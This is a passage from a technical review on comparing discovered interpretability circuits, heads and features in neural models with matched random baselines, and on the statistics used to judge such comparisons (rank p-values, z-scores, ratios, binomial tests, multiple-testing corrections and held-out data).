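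However, Das had matched those random hundreds to the original set, whose mean layer is 22.8. The heads chosen by the established score have a mean layer of 6.2, and 84 of them are in layers that the random draws never sampled. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the heads failed because of the score or because of their depth. Testing this would require a random hundred from the same early layers. Das did not run that control and makes no claim either way.

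### Matching what heads attend to and write

Heads in the same layer can behave very differently. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* studies heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The search picks heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about, so the discovered sets put three to six times as much attention on images as any layer-matched random set. They could beat the random sets simply because heads that attend to images matter for questions about images.

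To test this explanation, the researchers measured each head's average attention to image tokens on 200 unrelated images and divided the heads into five equal groups by that average. They replaced each discovered head with a random head from the same layer and group, without repeating heads or using any discovered ones. When a group ran out, they used the nearest group in that layer. The discovered sets that had beaten all their layer-matched controls on a removal test also beat all of these new controls, so a general tendency to attend to images does not explain that result.

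The match is only approximate. Each layer has 32 heads, so on average six or seven share a layer and a quintile, and several discovered heads in one group can leave too few candidates for controls. Quintiles are also coarse. The top one includes both the most image-focused heads and heads that barely qualify, so the discovered heads may still attend to images more than their controls do.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, matched heads on six measurements at once. They studied the IOI task early in training, when Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name ("John") to the correct one ("Mary"). In the 160-million-parameter model, they traced part of this error to 21 of the 144 heads, which copy the repeated name towards the output. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats, the logit difference moved towards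 the correct name.

Perhaps any heads that attend to names and write strongly at the end of the sentence would have had the same effect. To find out, Dahiya and Blondin measured six properties of every head:

- its attention from the final token to the first mention of the repeated name
- its attention from the final token to the second mention
- its attention from the final token to the other name
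- the size of its output at the final token
- how far that output pushes directly towards the repeated name
- how strongly the information it carries from the first mention depends on which name is there

They standardised each measurement within its layer, by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then ranked the other heads in the layer by their distance from each selected head:

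d(s, h) = √[(z₁(s) − z₁(h))² + … + (z₆(s) − z₆(h))²]

Here s is the selected head, h is a candidate control head, and z₁ to z₆ are the standardised measurements. Each of 200 control sets contained as many heads as the selected set, drawn from the closest candidates. Under the same replacement on the same new prompts, the selected heads changed the logit difference by +1.092, while the changes for the control sets ranged from −0.023 to +0.056.

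Beating random sets matched at this level supports a narrower claim than beating layer-matched sets. It suggests that the selected heads have an effect that their depth, attention pattern and output strength do not explain. How strongly it supports that claim depends on how close the matches are. Four of the 21 selected heads are in layer 4, which leaves only eight candidates to match them, and even the best matches among those eight may be poor.

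### Matching features

Some circuits consist of features instead of heads. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that ideally corresponds to one concept. A separately trained network, such as a sparse autoencoder, isolates these patterns. An attribution graph shows how the features active on a particular prompt influence one another and the output.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, sort the features in attribution graphs into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". To test the labels, they suppress the groups for one entity, amplify those for another and check whether the answer changes to match, for example from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. For each swap, they also draw three random feature sets that match the labelled set's number of features in each layer. They exclude every labelled group from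 the pool so that the random sets have no connection to the concepts.

On questions about US state capitals, the labelled features produced the intended answer in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, and the random features in 0.7%. Both used the same search for the best amplification strength.

A typical feature may have little influence on the output, which would make random features easy to beat. Birardi and Paulo therefore added a control matched on influence. It consists of the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, added in order until their total influence equals that of the labelled set. This control succeeded in 4.2% of the state-capital swaps. On questions about painters, the labelled features succeeded only 18.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for this control and 1.1% for random features. The labels still helped there, but their advantage was much smaller over this control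 than over random features.

The choice of outcome also mattered. In three of the four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they did not steer the model to the new one. A test that measured only suppression would have favoured the random sets in those areas.

Features also differ in how strongly they activate, so removing equal numbers of them can remove very different amounts of signal. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore matches the total amount removed. It adds random features one by one until their combined contribution to the residual stream is as large as that of the features under test, within a set tolerance. The two sets can then contain different numbers of features.

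*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares a set of features with random sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly their features activate. The researchers studied Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to correct itself when steering has pushed its answer off course. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing matched random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. Both removals had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempts, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

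Researchers can also check whether an effect holds among features of similar strength. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features tied to a single token with random features of matched magnitude from the same autoencoder. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even in the quarter with the weakest activations. The difference was larger in the strongest quarter, so activation strength affects the size of the effect but does not explain all of it.

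### Drawing outside or inside the discovered set

Most of these controls exclude the discovered units to avoid overlap, so they contain only units that the search did not select. In their initial screen, Dahiya and Blondin kept every head whose replacement helped on two measures. Every head available for their control sets had therefore failed that screen, which explains part of the gap between +1.092 and +0.056. The result still shows that the six measured properties are not enough to produce the effect.

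Drawing random sets from within the discovered set instead tests whether one part of it is special compared with the rest. Das wanted to know whether the heads that the audio model shares with its text model work because they are shared. Comparing the 71 shared heads in Ultravox with the 29 unshared ones would not have answered this, because the number of heads strongly affects steering. The top 25 heads steered correctly on 28% of trials, the top 50 on 69% and the top 100 on 98%. Das therefore compared each part with random sets of the same size drawn from the 100 discovered heads.

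Das also compared the shared heads with layer-matched sets of heads from outside the hundred. The table gives the percentage of trials steered correctly for all three audio models (chance is 16.7%).

| Model | Shared heads | Their score | Random, outside the hundred (mean of 5) | Random, inside the hundred (mean of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 97.5 | 15.2 | 93.6 |
| Ultravox | 71 | 95.0 | 23.7 | 91.7 |
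| SALMONN | 74 | 77.5 | 20.4 | 86.4 |

The shared heads do far better than random sets drawn from outside the discovered hundred in the same layers. But almost any two thirds of the discovered hundred does about as well as the shared heads, and in SALMONN these random sets did better on average. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the shared heads are enough to steer the model, but not that being shared makes them effective.

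The inside comparison could hardly have shown a large difference. Das compared a set of 71 shared heads with random sets of 71 heads drawn from the same hundred. Each random set must contain at least 71 + 71 − 100 = 42 of the shared heads, and on average contains about 50, so the random sets are about 70% shared.

Testing the 29 unshared heads gives a stronger contrast, because about 70% of the heads in a random set of 29 are shared. If being shared matters, the unshared heads should do worse than the random sets. They did in Qwen2-Audio, where the 34 unshared heads scored 27.5% and the three random sets scored 35.8%, 68.3% and 89.2%. But a set no different from the random ones would come last of the four a quarter of the time. The gap in Ultravox was small, and in SALMONN the unshared heads did slightly better than the random average. Das concludes that the results don't settle the question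 for any of the models.

### When matching goes too far

Closer matching can hide a real effect, a problem epidemiologists call overmatching. Suppose a circuit works because its heads attend to a particular token. Random heads that attend to that token just as strongly may work equally well, and the comparison will then show no difference even though the explanation of the circuit is correct.

Two of the six measurements matched in *Copying Before Suppression*, the push towards the repeated name and the sensitivity to which name appears first, nearly define copying. A head that matched perfectly on both would probably be a copying head itself. This makes the clear win in the original 160-million-parameter model more impressive, but a narrow result hard to interpret.

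In a separately trained model of the same size, Dahiya and Blondin found that the selected heads only narrowly beat the best control set, changing the logit difference by +0.319 compared with +0.316. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, the selected heads scored +0.240 and the best control set +0.250. That put the selected heads at the 99th percentile of the controls. The comparison alone does not show whether the selected heads are less distinctive in this model or the control sets include other heads that do some of the same copying.

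Matching by layer can also be excessive. If the claim is that a behaviour depends on the middle layers, random heads from those layers cannot test it, and the relevant comparison is with random heads drawn from any layer. A control should share the properties that might otherwise explain the result, but differ in the property the claim is about.

A random baseline cannot match every property of a circuit. Das considered whether the heads chosen by the established attention score failed because high-scoring heads are especially disruptive. Testing this directly would require another hundred heads with equally high scores, but the chosen hundred are by definition the highest-scoring in the model, so a control set can match their depth but not their scores.

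Comparing a circuit with several kinds of matched random sets is often more informative than using only the strictest match. If the circuit outperforms random sets drawn from any layer but not layer-matched ones, its advantage probably comes from which layers its heads are in. If it outperforms layer-matched sets but not sets that also match its attention, the attention pattern probably explains the advantage. The second result would undermine a claim that these particular heads are special, but it would fit a claim that heads with this attention pattern carry out the behaviour.

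## Turning random draws into a verdict

The tests give one score for the discovered circuit and a spread of scores, called the null distribution, for the random ones. Researchers compare the two with five common statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same result.

### Percentile and rank p-value

The percentile is the share of random circuits that the discovered circuit beats. A circuit that beats 192 of 200 is at the 96th percentile. This figure is easy to understand but doesn't reflect the number of draws, so a circuit that beats all 10 random circuits gets the same 100% as one that beats all 1,000.

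The rank p-value takes the number of draws into account. If b of the R random circuits score at least as well as the discovered one, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The formula comes from assuming that the discovered circuit is one more random draw. Every ordering of the R + 1 scores would then be equally likely, so the discovered circuit would rank among the top b + 1 with probability (b + 1)/(R + 1). A small p-value means that a random draw would rarely rank so high. It is not the probability that the circuit is spurious. The discovered circuit also has an advantage over the random ones because it was chosen by a search.

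With R random draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), which a circuit gets if it beats every draw. This minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.004 for 250. With fewer than 19 draws, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/R, without the two 1s, produces too many false positives. If the discovered circuit is no different from a random draw, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R. With 20 draws, b/R is 0.05 or less when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

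Using b/R can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. Phipson and Smyth describe a genetics study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero. Shi and colleagues take the same shortcut in a separate test of whether the complement's performance is independent of the full model's. They divide by the number of permutations without adding 1, and they list one p-value as 0.000.

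The formula with the 1s is exact if the draws all differ from one another and from the discovered circuit. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states this condition for permutation tests. If draws can repeat, the formula gives a value slightly too high, which makes the test conservative. The error is negligible unless the pool allows very few different circuits.

### Distance from the random mean

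The z-score measures how far the discovered circuit lies from the average random circuit, in standard deviations:

z = (score of the discovered circuit − mean of the random scores) / standard deviation of the random scores

Unlike the rank p-value, the z-score shows how far the discovered circuit outscores the random ones. But it depends as much on the spread of the random circuits' scores as on how good the discovered circuit is. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, two discovered sets of heads score 17 and 19 standard deviations above the mean of 250 layer-matched random sets in a removal test, a difference of 0.11 to 0.13 on a probability scale. The z-scores are so large because removing random heads had almost no effect, so the random scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.007. Small random edge sets can also produce large z-scores, since most score about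 the same as an empty circuit.

A z-score can be converted to a probability only if the shape of the null distribution is known. Under a normal distribution, a result 17 standard deviations from the mean would be almost impossible by chance, but 250 draws are too few to show whether the distribution is still normal that far out. The rank p-value of 0.004 does not depend on the distribution's shape.

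The ratio divides the discovered circuit's score by the mean random score. If a discovered circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, the ratio is 31 when the random circuits average 0.10 and 310 when they average 0.01, although the gap between the scores hardly changes. When they average −0.10, the ratio is −31, so a circuit that clearly beats the random ones appears to fail. Seth and colleagues include both the z-score and the ratio in CircuitKIT, but the software shows a warning flag instead of a ratio when the random mean is zero or negative.

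The ratio is unreliable when the mean is close to zero, even if the mean is positive, and the same is true of ratios between amounts of damage. In one comparison in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removing the selected heads did 34 times as much damage as removing a matched random set did on average, across ten such sets. Removing the random sets changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the standard error of that average is about 1.6 points. If the true average were −2 points, the ratio would be about 8, and if it were slightly positive, the ratio would be meaningless. The raw difference of about 17 points depends much less on which random sets were drawn.

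### Beating a stated share of random circuits

Shi and colleagues let the researcher choose how demanding the comparison should be. The researcher picks a fraction q, and the null hypothesis is that the discovered circuit beats at most that fraction of all the random circuits that the sampling rule could produce. If the true fraction is exactly q, the number of wins in n draws follows a binomial distribution, like the number of successes in n tosses of a biased coin. For w wins, the p-value is the probability of winning at least that often:

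p = the sum, for k from w to n, of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k)

Shi and colleagues use 100 draws, q = 0.9 and a 5% significance level. The p-value is 0.058 with 95 wins and 0.024 with 96, so the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A circuit that truly beats only 90% of random circuits could easily beat 91 or 92 of the 100 by luck.

With too few draws, the test cannot reject the null hypothesis even if every draw is a win. If n is 10 and q is 0.8, the probability of ten wins is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, which is too high to reject at the 5% level. Rejection at that level requires at least 14 draws for q = 0.8, 29 for q = 0.9 and 299 for q = 0.99.

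By coincidence, the rank p-value also falls below 5% at 96 wins with 100 draws. If a circuit beats 920 of 1,000 random circuits, its binomial p-value for q = 0.9 is about 0.02, which is good evidence that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits. Its rank p-value is 81/1,001, or 0.08, and more draws would not lower it, because about 8% of random circuits perform at least as well. A paper that reports "p < 0.05" therefore has to specify the test and, for the binomial test, the value of q.

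### One circuit, six answers

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. Its score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen top-quark jet above a randomly chosen background jet. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect classifier scores 1, and the full model scores 0.979.

To find the circuit, the researchers removed each of the 16 heads in turn, averaged the damage over five separately trained copies of the model, and took the six heads that mattered most. On their own, these six reach an AUC of 0.953, or 97.3% of the full model's. The 200 random sets of six average 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of them score at least 0.953. These figures give the following results:

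| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 192/200 | 96% |
| Rank p-value | (8 + 1)/(200 + 1) | 0.045 |
| z-score | (0.953 − 0.869)/0.125 | 0.67 |
| Ratio to the random mean | 0.953/0.869 | 1.10 |
| Binomial p-value, q = 0.9 | 192 or more wins in 200 | 0.001 |
| Binomial p-value, q = 0.95 | 192 or more wins in 200 | 0.33 |

The rank p-value is just under 5%. But the z-score makes the circuit look unremarkable, because about a quarter of values in a normal distribution lie more than 0.67 standard deviations above the mean.

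The two disagree because the distribution is strongly skewed. Several random sets score above 0.93, while others fall below 0.65. The low scores reduce the mean slightly but greatly increase the standard deviation. For example, if 80% of the random sets scored 0.93 and the other 20% scored 0.625, the mean would be 0.869 and the standard deviation 0.122, almost the same as in the study. A circuit at 0.953 would beat every random set, yet its z-score would be only about 0.7.

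A circuit's AUC also cannot exceed 1, which is only 1.05 standard deviations above the random mean. The full model's 0.979 is 0.88 standard deviations above it. A one-sided z-test at the usual 5% level requires 1.64, so no circuit could pass one here. Because the distribution is so broad, the researchers report the percentile instead of a p-value based on the z-score.

Ranks depend only on order, so the low scores don't distort them. But the evidence is weaker than "significant at the 5% level" might suggest. The binomial test supports the claim that the circuit beats more than 90% of six-head sets, but not that it beats more than 95%. If 4% of all sets do as well as the circuit, as the sample suggests, another 200 draws would give a rank p-value above 0.05 about 28% of the time.

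Four per cent of the 8,008 possible sets is about 320. Allowing for sampling error, the true number could plausibly be from about 140 to 620. Only testing every set would give the exact number. The researchers draw the suitably modest conclusion that the circuit does better than typical sets of its size but is not uniquely good.

### How far draws vary

The 200 draws in the jet study showed how much results vary between random circuits. Many studies use only one random circuit or a handful, and a single draw can be very unrepresentative.

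Das drew five layer-matched random sets of 29 heads for Ultravox. In the steering test, one set succeeded on 0.8% of trials and another on 65.0%, while the 29 discovered heads succeeded on 38.3%. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that the discovered heads were about 38 points better than random or 27 points worse, depending on the draw. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads drawn in the same way all succeeded on between 13.3% and 15.8% of trials.

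Set size does not explain the difference. When Das increased the set size from 29 to 71 heads in Ultravox, the range shrank from 64 points to 26, but in Qwen2-Audio an increase from 34 to 66 heads widened it from 2.5 points to 15.8. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread in each new setting. Five draws are also likely to understate the spread, since a sixth draw made the same way has a one in three chance of landing outside the range of the first five.

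Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found a similar spread when testing a method for locating attention heads responsible for social bias. The models answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and Alam counted an answer as unfair if it chose one of the groups. With no heads removed, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave unfair answers 76.2% of the time. Removing ten random heads from the same layers as those the method selected gave rates from 64.1% to 100%, depending on the draw. For a Llama model that started at 70.8%, the range was 60.3% to 88.6%. If the lowest Qwen draw had been the only control, removing random heads would have appeared to reduce bias.

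The steering test in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* is just as unstable. Its score, which can range from −1 to 1, is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers force the heads to attend to the right part of the image, minus the probability when they force them to attend to a wrong part. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The researchers note that two earlier papers on such heads each relied on a single random set.

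Xu reports the same problem in the appendix to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The main experiments removed heads from three language models and compared the result with one matched random set for each model. The appendix adds eight more random sets per model. The table gives accuracy on a repeated-pattern task, in per cent:

| Model | No heads removed | Original random set | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range of the eight |
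|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60 |

In Pythia 1B, the original random set was an extreme draw compared with the other eight. Removing it multiplied accuracy by nine, which on its own might have suggested that those layers normally suppress the behaviour. Xu tried three further ablations to explain the increase and found no consistent mechanism. In OLMo 1B, the original set was at the median.

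Xu recommends at least five draws when the random sets have a large or surprising effect, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. Relying on one draw in the second case is risky, because it cannot show whether its small effect is typical. If the original Pythia draw had been the one that left accuracy at 0.65%, nothing would have indicated that another draw could raise it to 36%.

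A 95% confidence interval for the mean random score narrows as draws accumulate, but the scores of individual random circuits stay just as spread out. One set of visual heads had a steering score of 0.173, while its 20 random sets averaged −0.086, with an interval from −0.176 to 0.003. This interval shows only that the discovered set beats the average random set. Two of the 20 random sets did at least as well as the discovered one, so the rank p-value is 0.14.

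A large ratio can mislead in the same way. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Pythia's 38-point loss on the successor task was 1.8 times the average for the ten random sets. But the random losses had a standard deviation of 29.5 points, so the z-score is only about 0.6. At least one random set caused a larger loss, so the rank p-value is at least 0.18.

### Why resampling the test items does not help

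Researchers often put error bars on a score by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of test items at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on the particular items.

If a researcher does this for the difference between a discovered circuit and one random circuit, both circuits stay fixed throughout. The resulting interval can show that the discovered circuit would beat that random circuit on other items, but not that it would beat another random circuit. For one random circuit tested on n independent items, the variance of the measured score has two parts:

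total variance = variance between draws + (variance between items)/n

Testing more items reduces only the second part of the uncertainty. Das's comparisons used 120 trials each. If the trials were independent and the success rate were around 50%, the standard error from the trials would be about 4.6 points. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the trials come from only 20 recordings. The random sets in Ultravox differed by up to 64 points, so most of the uncertainty would have remained even with unlimited recordings. Das therefore gives no bootstrap intervals for differences between a fixed set and a random control.

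Bootstrapping is still useful for comparing two fixed circuits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends running both on the same inputs and analysing the difference between their scores on each input, which often varies much less than the scores do separately. Using the same inputs for every random circuit helps in a similar way, because an unusually easy batch then raises all the scores together.

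Tests on individual items can also measure something different from what a random baseline measures. Alam compared the model's answers to each question before and after removing a set of heads, to see whether the removal had changed its behaviour. Such a test can detect a real change even if most random sets would have caused one just as large. Alam's ten random sets per model can be used to check for this, but ten draws cannot give a rank p-value below 0.09.

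### Many circuits and the number of draws

Researchers usually test more than one circuit, perhaps across several tasks, circuit sizes, discovery methods or models, and each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If 12 useless circuits are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by m. Shi and colleagues apply it when they test whether a circuit needs each of its edges. Holm's method protects equally well against even one false positive but is less strict. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes the procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one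 before it.

With R random draws, the p-value can't fall below 1/(R + 1), which becomes a serious obstacle when a correction for multiple tests multiplies it. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tests 12 ways of selecting heads and applies Holm's method to the removal results. The two discovered sets with 250 random controls beat all of those controls, so they have the lowest possible p-value, 1/251. Multiplied by 12, this is 0.048, so they only just pass. Five other discovered sets also beat all their random sets, but the researchers drew only 20 for each, and their p-value of 1/21 becomes 0.48 after the correction. These five effects may be real, but 20 draws were too few for any of them to pass.

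Running more tests therefore requires more draws. The last column of the table gives the largest number of tests for which a circuit that beats every draw is still significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.

| Draws | Lowest rank p-value | Wins needed in the binomial test (q = 0.9, 5% level) | Most tests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | impossible | 0 |
| 20 | 0.048 | impossible | 1 |
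| 50 | 0.020 | 49 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 96 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 188 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 234 | 12 |

The floor constrains the binomial test less. A circuit that beats all of 100 draws has a binomial p-value of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, which is still significant after correcting for more than a thousand tests. The p-value can be this small because the test supports a weaker claim, that the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits.

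Correcting each result separately can also hide an overall pattern. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beat all of its 100 random edge sets. After a Bonferroni correction, each p-value would be 75/101, or 0.74, so no circuit would pass. But if the discovered circuits were no better than random draws, we would expect fewer than one of the 75 to beat all 100 of its random sets. Together, the results are very strong evidence that circuits from this method generally beat random edge sets.

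Selecting the best of several candidates creates the same problem in a less visible form. In Xu's recipe, researchers list the attention patterns that a task might need, find a candidate circuit for each, and accept the one whose removal does the most damage relative to removing matched random heads. With five candidates, the best one's margin is partly luck, so its ordinary p-value is too low. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting the uncorrected estimate next to a Bonferroni-corrected interval to show how much the selection matters. It also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false, which suits large searches where a few mistakes are tolerable.

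### Held-out data

Every statistic described so far can fail if the researcher scores the circuit on the same examples used to find it. Some heads will look important on those examples by chance, and the search will tend to pick them. Random circuits don't benefit from this, so matching them to the discovered circuit by size or layer does not remove the bias.

Choosing heads and testing them on the same prompts can make a circuit look much better than random sets even when its heads have no real effect. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, but noise gives each a small apparent effect on a particular batch of prompts. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed and that the apparent effects add up. If a researcher picks the 26 heads with the highest apparent effects and tests them on the same batch, their combined effect will be about eight standard deviations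 above the mean for random sets of 26 heads. This advantage will disappear on a new batch of prompts.

The usual solution is to find the circuit on one set of examples and compare the same circuit with random ones on another set. Das found heads on the first 50 recordings and ran the main tests on recordings from the hundredth onwards. Alam selected heads on 60 questions and evaluated them on 80 others, and no combination of trait and social groups appeared in both sets. The study of visual heads also changed the type of image, selecting heads using comics and everyday photographs and testing them on images from another dataset.

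The jet study ran its interpretability analyses on the test set, so the selection and the final comparison probably shared some jets. With 16 heads to rank and thousands of jets for each measurement, any bias from this overlap is likely to be small. But the rank p-value of 0.045 was only just below 0.05, and one more random set at or above 0.953 would have raised it to 0.0498.

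## Tests that keep only the circuit

In 2024, Shi and colleagues took six circuits from earlier papers and compared them with random circuits, running each circuit alone. Two belong to small transformers compiled from a known program. The other four come from trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, is in a model with four attention layers. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, is in a model with two attention layers.

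The faithfulness score was the squared difference between the circuit's task score and the full model's, so a circuit also does badly if it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

### Enlarging the random circuits

The sufficiency test checks whether the discovered circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues built the random circuits from whole paths and used a binomial test on 100 draws. They ran the test with random circuits of the same size as the discovered one, then with increasingly large ones to find how large random circuits must be to match its faithfulness.

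The IOI and Greater-Than circuits still outperformed random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

A small circuit can outperform a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges. If every edge is equally likely to be missing, the random circuit lacks about 23 of the 235 or so edges in the Greater-Than circuit. Each missing edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt, where the first year ends in "01" and almost any later year would be a valid answer. Together, these edges can pull the prediction well away from the full model's.

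A circuit can beat random circuits of this size and still fall far short of matching the model. All four circuits failed the equivalence test, in which an ideal circuit would outscore the model on about half of the prompts. The Greater-Than circuit outscored the model on 7% of prompts, the induction circuit on 3%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the IOI circuit on 24%.

### What the catch-up size means

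As random circuits include more edges, they must eventually perform as well as the discovered circuit, because a random circuit with 100% of the edges is the full model. If the discovered circuit produces the whole behaviour and needs all of its edges to do so, random circuits should match its performance about as often as they contain it.

This gives a prediction for each size. With 100 draws, the discovered circuit passes only if at most four random circuits beat it. If draws are uniform and the discovered circuit has 24 necessary edges, 4% of random circuits contain them all once they have about 87% of the model's edges. For a circuit with 235 necessary edges, the figure is about 99%. Larger discovered circuits should therefore pass against larger random circuits, simply because a random circuit has to contain more necessary edges to match them.

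The figures of 90% and 30% therefore do not measure how good a circuit is. The induction circuit did best of the four on Shi and colleagues' stricter tests, although random circuits caught up with it early. Overall, the discovered circuits' advantage fell as the chance of containment under path sampling rose.

Results can depart from this pattern in either direction. Random circuits may match the discovered circuit more often than they contain it, because some of its edges are unnecessary or because other edges can do the same job. If random circuits contain the discovered circuit and still do worse, the extra edges must be lowering their scores. The discovered circuit's score then depends partly on leaving out certain edges, such as those into heads that make the correct answer less likely.

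The docstring and induction circuits had similar catch-up curves but different containment curves, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit is closer to the ideal. Their single-edge tests point the same way. Every edge of the induction circuit mattered significantly more than randomly added edges did, but fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges passed this check. (The paper's main table nevertheless lists the docstring circuit as having no unnecessary edges.)

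The curve detects unnecessary edges poorly in large circuits. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges without making it less faithful. If only 118 edges are necessary, a uniform draw of 90% of the model's edges contains them all about four times in a million, so the circuit should outperform random draws of that size whether it needs 118 edges or all 235. The results would differ noticeably only for draws above about 97% of the model.

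### Contextual decomposition

Hsu and colleagues applied the same test to circuits from their own discovery method, contextual decomposition. The method splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen head and the rest, then follows both parts forward to measure how much the head contributes to later heads or to the output. For each task, they tested the most faithful circuit they had found.

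Their circuits beat at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's units on IOI and Greater-Than, and up to about 80% on docstrings. The paper's abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the 80% is the share of random circuits they beat and doesn't measure how much more faithful they are.

The test used only ten random circuits at each size, so even beating all ten would not be significant against the 80% threshold. A circuit that beats eight of ten could plausibly beat anywhere from 44% to 97% of all random circuits of that size. The results therefore show only roughly where the advantage fades.

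The Greater-Than circuit has eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If all eight were necessary, its advantage over random circuits should have lasted until the random circuits had about 82% of the heads, because fewer than 20% of smaller ones would contain all eight. The advantage faded at about 60%, so some of the random circuits probably did well without all eight heads, although ten draws are too few to be sure. For the docstring circuit, which has ten of 32 heads, the same calculation gives about 87%, fairly close to the observed 80%.

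### Large circuits in CircuitKIT

More recent papers usually compare circuits at one matched size. In the validation study for CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues searched for IOI and Greater-Than circuits in six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit kept 70% of the model's heads and MLPs, and all 12 circuits scored higher than the average random subgraph of the same size.

In five of the IOI comparisons, the ratio of the circuit's score to the random average ranged from 1.2 for Gemma-2-2B to 7.2 for Llama-3.2-1B. In the other seven comparisons, including all six for Greater-Than, the random average was zero or negative, so the ratio was undefined. An undefined ratio shows only that the circuit's score was positive and the random average was not, and the gap between them could still be small. It therefore doesn't support Seth and colleagues' description of these seven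 as the strongest separation.

The ratios also don't show how much the random subgraphs' scores vary, and the paper gives neither their standard deviation nor the number of random draws behind each average. This probably doesn't matter for a ratio of 7.2, but a ratio of 1.2 could mean either that the circuit narrowly beat every random subgraph or that many of them beat it.

Random subgraphs did very badly even with 70% of the components. If a behaviour depends on ten particular components, only about 3% of such subgraphs contain all ten (0.7^10). Size alone does not guarantee a good score when many components have to be present together, so outperforming random subgraphs of this size is some evidence in favour of a discovered circuit.

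A circuit's advantage over random circuits may still depend on how the other components are ablated. Seth and colleagues also looked for a circuit behind refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using harmful and benign requests. The circuit, with 256 of 364 components, scored 1.71 times as high as random subgraphs and 1.44 times as high as the components with the largest weights. In that test, the components outside the circuit took their values from a benign request. When the researchers set those components to zero instead, the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model does with benign ones. They report no random scores under zero ablation, so the comparison supports the circuit only when the other components take their values from a benign request.

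### Small circuits and a floor of zero

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small while preserving a behaviour. After training on 12 behaviours, the policy found circuits for seven new ones, each with 480 to 1,175 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Khadka then replaced each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size. The random subgraphs had a normalised faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven behaviours, while the discovered circuits scored, for example, 0.997 on choosing a gendered pronoun and 0.83 on a simple syllogism.

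Almost any working circuit would have achieved this seemingly overwhelming win. The path calculation for uniform draws gives about three complete routes from input to output in a random set of 480 edges, and roughly 1,400 in a set of 1,175, out of more than 10^22 in the full model. Having some complete routes is also not enough, because a behaviour such as IOI needs several particular components to work in sequence. A small random circuit therefore scores about the same as an empty one. Beating a random circuit shows that the discovered circuit does something, which a normalised faithfulness score well above zero already shows. The same caution applies to the 75 edge circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all of which beat their random sets.

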